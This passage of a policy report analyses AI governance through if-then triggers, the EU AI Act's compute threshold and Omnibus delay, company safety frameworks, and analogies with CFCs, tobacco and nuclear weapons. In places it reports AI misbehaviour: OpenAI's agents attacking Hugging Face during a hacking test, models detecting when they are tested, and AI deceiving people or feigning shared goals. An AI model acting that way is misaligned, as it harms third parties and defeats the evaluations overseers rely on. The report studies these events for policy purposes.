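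| Fixed date, from the slow forecast | Ready 18 months late | Ready on time |
| Trigger at one-eighth of the dangerous level | Ready on time | Ready 9 months early |
| Trigger at 30% of the dangerous level | Ready 5 months late | Ready on time |

The two forecasters will still argue about where to put the trigger, but being wrong matters less. With a trigger, the safeguards are at most nine months early or five months late, whereas a fixed date can make them 18 months early or late.

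A shorter lead time reduces the disagreement further. If the safeguards took only three months to build, the fast forecaster would put the trigger at 59% of the dangerous level and the slow one at 74%. Preparing the response in advance, as the Northwest planned to do with pre-licensed power plants, therefore makes a trigger more useful. (The example assumes constant testing. If developers test every six months, a model could pass the trigger just after a test, and up to half a year of the warning would be lost.)

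### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, includes a trigger of this kind. Among general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, it imposes the strictest duties on those with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's official text of *Article 51* still had that figure in July 2026. California's threshold is ten times higher, which suggests that neither number marks a known point at which models become dangerous.

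By setting a threshold for training compute, legislators in effect predicted that models above it would be unusually capable. The official explanation, in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, describes training compute as one of several approximations for capability and calls the threshold an initial one.

One clear advantage of compute over tests of ability is that developers know it in advance, because they have to reserve computing power before a large training run. They must therefore notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, according to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A test of ability can't give this much warning because it requires a model to test.

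The threshold has become less useful as a measure of capability. Like California's, it leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer questions. Out-Law reported that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 led EU policymakers to consider changing the number. The threshold has been more useful for finding the largest developers. In 2024 only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk, and training one cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

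The law allows for misclassification in both directions. A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence of what its model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case.

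#### Up or down?

The Commission can change the threshold through a *delegated act*, which doesn't require a new law, though the European Parliament or the Council can object. This is easier than in California, where a department can only recommend changes to the Legislature, and it serves a similar purpose to the Montreal Protocol's revision clause. But it is unclear whether the threshold should go up or down.

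The Commission says it may update the threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models, which would mean raising it as the largest training runs grow. But the law also requires the Commission to take account of better algorithms, which let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. To keep covering models with that ability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold.

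Suppose that each year the largest training runs grow fourfold and the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds. After three years, a threshold meant to catch the most advanced models should be 64 times higher, and one meant to catch a fixed level of ability should be 27 times lower. Leaving the threshold at 10²⁵ would achieve neither aim. Better data on AI progress would help the Commission calculate both numbers, but it would still have to choose whether the law should target the most advanced models or dangerous ones.

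Carey argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the Act makes uncertainty about these models part of the law instead of resolving it, because "systemic risk" is less a concrete threshold than a placeholder for what nobody knows. That is a fair description, though the term's flexibility also lets the Commission act on dangers that legislators did not foresee.

### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

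The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. That same summer, the EU postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit checks and medical devices, through an amending law known as the Omnibus. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The Commission originally proposed a trigger for these rules too. They would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that companies had the standards and other support they needed to comply, or on a final date if that took too long, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* reports that the adopted law has fixed dates instead.

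| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The adopted dates are the latest that the proposal allowed. They gave companies certainty but removed the chance of protecting the public earlier if the standards were ready by the spring of 2027. But tying the start date to the readiness of the standards would have given anyone who wanted the rules to start later a reason to slow down work on the standards.

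The official reasons for the delay do not include a forecast of AI progress. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) attributes the delay to missing standards and guidance, and to the late appointment of national authorities and the bodies that would check high-risk systems. The opening recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give much the same reasons and add that complying had proved more burdensome than expected. Negotiators announcing their deal said the postponement would prevent legal uncertainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

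The official reasons for the Omnibus may be incomplete. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) describes it as deregulation in response to growing geopolitical competition. The Commission wrote no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real options to compare. That argument is hard to accept, since Parliament and the Council later chose a different option for the starting date.

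The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses that already exist, while the rules for the most advanced models went ahead. Differences in readiness explain this better than uncertainty about future AI, which should have delayed the rules for advanced models first. The general-purpose rules apply to few companies, which already had a code of practice to follow, whereas the high-risk rules apply to far more companies and need authorities in every member state. The same Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, because such systems were already widely used and causing harm.

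Ojanen and colleagues surveyed experts in mid-2024, and most agreed that putting laws into practice would do more to keep AI regulation useful than the laws' technical details or scope. Only 29 people took part, very few of them from industry, but the Omnibus supports their view.

Forecasts of AI progress don't explain the delay, but how much harm it could do depends on how fast AI progresses. Stand-alone systems got an extra 16 months. In that time, the length of task that AI can do would grow 16-fold if it doubles every four months, and about fivefold if it doubles every seven. Someone who expects AI to take over hiring decisions quickly has more reason to regret the postponement.

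### What the companies' triggers caused

#### Anthropic

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined safety levels and promised to pause development or release if it lacked the safeguards a model's level required. To prepare for the third level, the company had to hire many more people in security and related teams, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In May 2025, it released a model with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, which is the kind of buffer Karnofsky recommends.

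In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew its pledge to pause in cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its chief executive has said that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead that it considers significant.

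In 2024 Karnofsky suggested that companies include an "escape clause" that would apply if a developer outside the agreement was close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's new condition is easier to meet, because the competitor only has to be close behind. The condition is defensible, since a pause by one developer achieves little if the others carry on. But a promise to pause would matter most when competition is close, because that is when a company is most tempted to skip safeguards.

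The new policy relies more on published risk reports and plans for safety work. Outsiders can check these reports, and METR found that Anthropic's August report understated how fast the company's AI research was speeding up. That November, Anthropic voluntarily delayed training and called for the industry to slow down.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's original 2023 framework graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and continue developing it only if it scored high or below.

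OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking ability in February 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it said Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

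The trigger therefore led to tighter controls and restricted access, which may have prevented serious harm, but it did not stop the model's release. Even the 2023 wording could allow release, because it called for grading models with their safeguards in place, and a model that refuses dangerous requests might score much lower. Outsiders would have to trust OpenAI's judgement that the refusals are reliable enough. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in August, but that followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the pause can't be attributed entirely to the threshold.

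The agents carried out the attack in July, during a test of their hacking ability and before OpenAI had said that any model might be Critical. Companies need such tests to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. Because testing can itself lead to harm, as it did here, the safeguards for it have to be in place before anyone knows how dangerous the model is.

### Which policies need a trigger

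Some policies can be adopted without waiting for a particular event. In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues separate measures worth having on any timeline from those that make sense only on some, and suggest what should prompt each type. AI models wrote most of the review's first draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Expert staff, model testing, tracking of AI progress, international forums | Now, whatever the forecast |
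| Support for research, infrastructure and training | Continuously, whatever the forecast |
| Security and safety rules | When tests demonstrate a dangerous capability |
| Help for displaced workers | When jobs or wages change, with the programmes built beforehand |

Decision-makers bet on a short timeline for AI progress when they introduce a strict safety requirement soon, and on a long one when they leave labour policy until later. Sarma and colleagues ask them to state openly which bet they are making and to plan when to reconsider it.

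The sorting is useful, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. For security, the review advises planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, arguing that being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building testing facilities too early. People who expect slow progress could accept this argument for testing facilities and still reject it for a ban. Sarma and colleagues also report the objection that, with such reasoning, anyone can defend almost any spending on precautions by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

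The review advises caution about going further and tying automatic responses to "trip wires". AI models have passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance once they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. The review still recommends triggers, but for reconsidering a plan instead of carrying out a fixed response.

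*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar observation but draws the opposite conclusion. Its author imagines promises a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as to pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. AI models have since done such things or come close, so the author thinks companies should pause now.

Neither argument shows that advance commitments fail. Hardly anyone had promised to do anything when AI passed a bar exam, so governments' inaction is unsurprising. Writing a trigger for 2020 is also easy once you know what happened afterwards. The record of Anthropic and OpenAI is better evidence because they made promises in advance. They added safeguards at their thresholds, but their promises to stop proved much weaker.

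### When triggers fail

#### The measure stops working

Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. Even two working weeks are 80 hours, five times the length of the longest tasks METR considers it can measure reliably. AI could therefore meet this condition without anyone being able to show it, and sceptics could reasonably doubt that it had.

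A good trigger therefore needs a rule for when its test is no longer informative. Drafters could treat an inconclusive result as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did in 2025. This is safer, but it can subject a harmless model to extra requirements because good tests are lacking. They could instead allow a fixed period for developing a better test, which is less burdensome if the danger is still far off.

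#### People reinterpret the threshold

The review's other suggested trigger is that AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents could complete nearly half of its shorter research tasks. An observer could conclude that the company was close to the trigger by counting those tasks, or far from it by counting core ideas, most of which its staff credited to people.

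The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the test result. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These statements are compatible because the threshold covers only part of the danger. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the assessment and would have faced the consequences of a different answer. Karnofsky expects that if-then commitments will eventually need qualified outside auditors and the force of law.

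#### The response takes longer than the warning

Even an accurate trigger is useless if the response comes too late. For hacking ability, OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months. The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will start to apply 40 months after the AI Act entered into force. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a response that took 40 months would need a trigger at about one-thousandth of the dangerous level if the ability doubled every four months, or one-fiftieth if it doubled every seven. A trigger that low would cover many harmless models, and few legislatures would accept it.

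Some harms build up through many small incidents, with no clear moment to act. Karnofsky thinks governments may handle these better by watching for them and reacting. But reacting is too late once a developer has published a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. A trigger for models whose weights will be published has to apply before release.

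## Which features of the earlier stalls recur in the AI debate

The table compares the AI debate with the four earlier disputes on seven features. In the last column, a match is strong if the AI evidence fits the pattern closely and partial if only some of it does.

| Feature | CFCs | Northwest electricity | Tobacco | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action is the default | Yes | No, construction continued | Yes | Yes | Strong in Congress |
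| Those who would bear the cost ask for more evidence | Yes | Yes, in Seattle | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| People offer research in place of a decision | Yes, in 1985 | No | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Critics dismiss a short run of fast growth | Yes | No, planners extended it | No | No | Strong |
| Each side picks its own point in a wide range | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Strong |
| Leading firms change position before an agreement | Yes | No | No, lawsuits forced concessions | No | Partial |
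| A visible event precedes action | Yes, the ozone hole | No | No | No | Absent so far |

### Delay and the demand for evidence

Congress fits the first feature closely. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* reports that 66% of registered voters in an October survey wanted more regulation of AI, but a veto, a filibuster or divisions among Democrats could still stop a bill.

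Rules can take effect or stay in force when legislators do nothing. The EU's rules for high-risk uses would have started in August 2026 if legislators hadn't passed a new law to postpone them. In the United States, state laws such as California's SB 53 stay in force unless somebody overrides them, so the gridlock that blocks a federal safety law also helps keep them in place.

The demand for more evidence recurs only partly in the AI debate. Martin Casado, whose firm invests in technology companies, wanted proof of AI's marginal risk before any new rules. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 by arguing that such rules should be federal, and Anthropic now wants a binding law. People who would bear a cost can also be right to ask for evidence. Seattle, for example, would have had to pay for a share of two nuclear plants, and an independent study gave it good reason to stay out.

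The Vienna Convention of 1985 promised research on ozone but set no limits on CFCs. The article in which Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for evidence-based AI policy is similar. It set four milestones, including a classification of risks and a blueprint for responding to them. Casper and colleagues call these "unworkably vague", because nobody can say what would count as reaching them. A research programme without a clear end point can delay a decision indefinitely, even if everyone involved is sincere. Newsom's 2024 veto is a weaker match, because he signed a law a year later, so research did not replace a decision for long. In Washington, a voluntary accord took the place of binding rules.

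Tobacco, which is not in the table, offers another parallel. Bommasani and colleagues report that weaker federal regulation overrode state efforts to deal with the harm from smoking. Cigarette companies lobbied for a single line of warning on packets and resisted a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. The attempts to override state AI laws could have a similar effect, although a company that operates nationally also has a legitimate reason to prefer one set of rules.

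### Arguments about growth

At the Rome workshop in 1986, a representative of European chemical manufacturers said that two years of rapid growth in CFC production were no guide to the long term. People who doubt METR's report on Anthropic can make much the same argument, since the acceleration it describes had lasted about a year and might partly reflect a single jump. This similarity doesn't make them wrong. Forecasters in the Pacific Northwest made the opposite mistake when they assumed that the growth of the previous two or three years would continue.

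The AI debate also closely resembles the earlier stalls in its wide range of forecasts. David Sacks cited slow progress as a reason not to worry, while Daniel Kokotajlo cites fast progress as a reason to intervene. The delegates in Rome eventually accepted a range of growth rates and tested controls on CFCs across it. American legislators have not agreed on a range for AI. Doing so might help them compare bills, but it wouldn't settle disputes over state powers or the race with China.

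### What came before agreement

DuPont and the main American CFC lobby group accepted limits about a year before the Montreal Protocol. The AI debate followed the same order in California, where Anthropic supported SB 53 before Governor Newsom signed it. In Washington, there has been industry support for regulation, but no law has followed.

A company's support for limits can also restrict what gets agreed. DuPont did not back the complete phase-out that campaigners wanted. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would make the largest developers test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. But the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent disaster that would cause losses above $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, and the Commerce Department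 would have to ask a federal judge to block it.

The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This makes Dario Amodei's later opposition to broad preemption weaker evidence of sincerity, though Anthropic may have changed its mind or consider these overrides narrow.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives to CFCs, and economic arrangements for who would bear the costs. AI companies could profit from limits that favour their own models or keep out smaller competitors, but they have no obvious substitute for advanced AI to sell. However, DuPont had no ready replacement for the main CFCs in 1986 either, and scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone hole. A first agreement on AI might therefore not require all three conditions to be fully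 met.

#### Events that did not lead to a law

The last feature is absent so far for the risks of the most advanced models. California, New York and the EU all passed their laws before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. After the attack, the federal government produced only the voluntary accord. (The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent did follow visible harm, but that is a different kind of risk.)

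One possible reason is that the attack did limited damage. In early November, Baker Botts noted that the leading companies had disclosed no incident that caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. National Law Review still thought comprehensive legislation might not pass "absent a major AI incident", which suggests that the summer's events had not been enough to prompt it.

The worm that spread across the internet in 1988 had a similar aftermath. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the student who wrote it became the first person convicted under a 1986 computer crime law. The weaknesses it had exposed remained, since redesigning a network was harder than prosecuting one student.

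Even the atomic bomb did not lead directly to an agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites an argument that the treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limiting the weapons.

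It may also be too early to judge the response to the Hugging Face attack. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole, but by the start of December 2026, fewer than five months had passed since the attack. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties have formed a caucus to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on its response. The caucus could speed up the response to the next incident.

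### Where the comparison breaks down

Cigarette companies played down the danger of their product, but AI developers publish many of the forecasts of fastest progress. Looking only for organised doubt could therefore miss exaggeration, which can help a company raise money. In this respect the AI debate is closer to the electricity case, where the utilities that wanted more power plants also supplied the high forecasts. Unlike the utilities, which did not ask for limits on construction, some AI companies have asked for limits on AI.

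AI also advances much faster. The Vienna meeting and the Montreal Protocol were 30 months apart. In that time, CFC production would grow by about 6% at 2.5% a year, while METR's time horizon would grow about 20-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 180-fold if it doubled every four. These figures show how much a forecast could change during a negotiation of ordinary length, although they measure ability rather than danger. Fast growth can also settle an argument sooner. Five more years of data would have barely helped to show which CFC growth rate was right, but an S-curve that researchers fitted to METR's data did badly within months.

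Scientists could measure ozone in the same units everywhere, and its loss was clearly harmful. AI has no comparable physical measure of risk. A time horizon measures what a model can do but not how much harm it will cause, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Computing power is easier to measure, but it is an increasingly poor guide even to what a model can do.

The expected benefits of AI are larger than those of cigarettes or CFC spray cans. Fossil fuels are a closer comparison, because whole economies depended on them and cutting their use too fast would have been costly. Bommasani and colleagues point out that seat belts make cars safer without stopping them from carrying people. Reporting AI incidents would likewise preserve AI's useful functions, but limiting its abilities might not. They also note that individuals can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat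 belt or giving up smoking, but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

Governments compete to lead in AI, and in this respect nuclear weapons are a better precedent than CFCs. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one account that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. If the United States were ahead in AI, China could see an American proposal to freeze progress the same way.

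### Published arguments about the analogies

#### Tobacco, climate change and ozone

Casper and colleagues defend the comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in debates on tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change, and they see similar arguments in the AI debate. They also cite a finding that most academic computer scientists had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them.

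The financial ties are a real similarity, but their effect is less clear because researchers at AI companies have also produced many of the warnings. The similar arguments prove little by themselves, because honest sceptics make them too. Ozone fits the playbook less well than tobacco, since better measurements did lower the estimates of ozone loss in the early 1980s. Casper and his co-authors themselves warn against taking a one-dimensional view of everyone who wants more evidence.

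They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the company's campaign. Green called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". He had good reason to think so, but "always" goes too far. Seattle's study led to a decision within months, and other utilities in the region would have saved a lot of money by waiting for similar evidence.

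Some reviewers of the draft California report objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies were, citing published safety reports, freely available models and tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives. But they cite a 2024 index on which major developers averaged only 31% for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

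Comparisons with ozone can make agreement look too easy. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, and agreed to phase out CFCs only later. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes an international body to control advanced AI, cites the Protocol as a precedent, but says only that scientists discovered CFCs were making a hole in the ozone layer and the world agreed to phase them out. The full history better supports a modest agreement that governments can tighten than an immediate halt.

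#### Nuclear weapons

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to reject the nuclear comparison. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no essential ingredient as easy to restrict as plutonium or enriched uranium, because chips can be smuggled and better algorithms reduce the need for them. AI also becomes more valuable gradually, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

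Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She defends the comparison, arguing that many of its uses don't require the two technologies to be alike. People can use it to find concepts for analysing rivalry between states, to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously, and to warn against policies that failed. It is also useful to find out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

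These positions conflict less than they seem to. The differences AI Frontiers lists are good reasons not to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they don't make the failure of the Baruch Plan irrelevant. The article also relies on analogy when it proposes models for AI governance, such as the bodies that regulate medicines and aviation.

RAND observes that people already use analogies for AI to justify proposals for governing it. They can therefore choose a convenient analogy just as they choose a convenient forecast. Someone who wants strict controls can cite nuclear weapons or tobacco, and someone who wants few can cite electricity or the early internet. Asking where each analogy fails is a useful check on both arguments.

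### The warnings that history leaves out

Reviewers also told the California group that its cases mostly described policy successes and left out failures. Histories of ignored warnings have a similar problem, because historians usually choose cases where they already know the warning was right. A reader can then mistake features common to any policy dispute for signs that a warning is sound.

Suppose experts issue 100 warnings about new technologies and 20 prove right. In 16 of those 20 cases, the companies involved demanded more evidence. Someone who studies only the correct warnings will find this demand in 80% of them and may conclude that it is a sign of real danger. Whether it is depends on how often companies made the same demand in the 80 cases that were false alarms.

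| False alarms in which companies demanded more evidence | All warnings that met this demand | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 64 of 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 32 of 80 | 48 | 33% |
| 8 of 80 | 24 | 67% |

In the first row, the demand for evidence is uninformative because 20% of all the warnings were right anyway, but in the last row it is a strong sign of danger. The history of the 20 correct warnings is the same in every row.

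The electricity case is a partial remedy because it shows that a demand for evidence and a wide range of forecasts can also appear when the high forecast is wrong. But one case cannot show how often this happens, and this one concerned a feared shortage of electricity rather than a hazard, so it reveals little about how often warnings of new dangers turn out to be false.

The surviving records are themselves biased, because lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' internal papers, and a company that was honestly unsure about a harmless product would rarely be sued in that way. Hatz notes that nuclear historians also worry about biases in the record and about drawing lessons from a single case.

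A fairer comparison would start with the warnings instead of the disasters. Researchers could list every serious warning about a new technology that a government received in a given decade, record who asked for more evidence and how officials responded, and only then check which warnings came true. Some warnings would be hard to classify, because a danger that people prevent can look like a false alarm.
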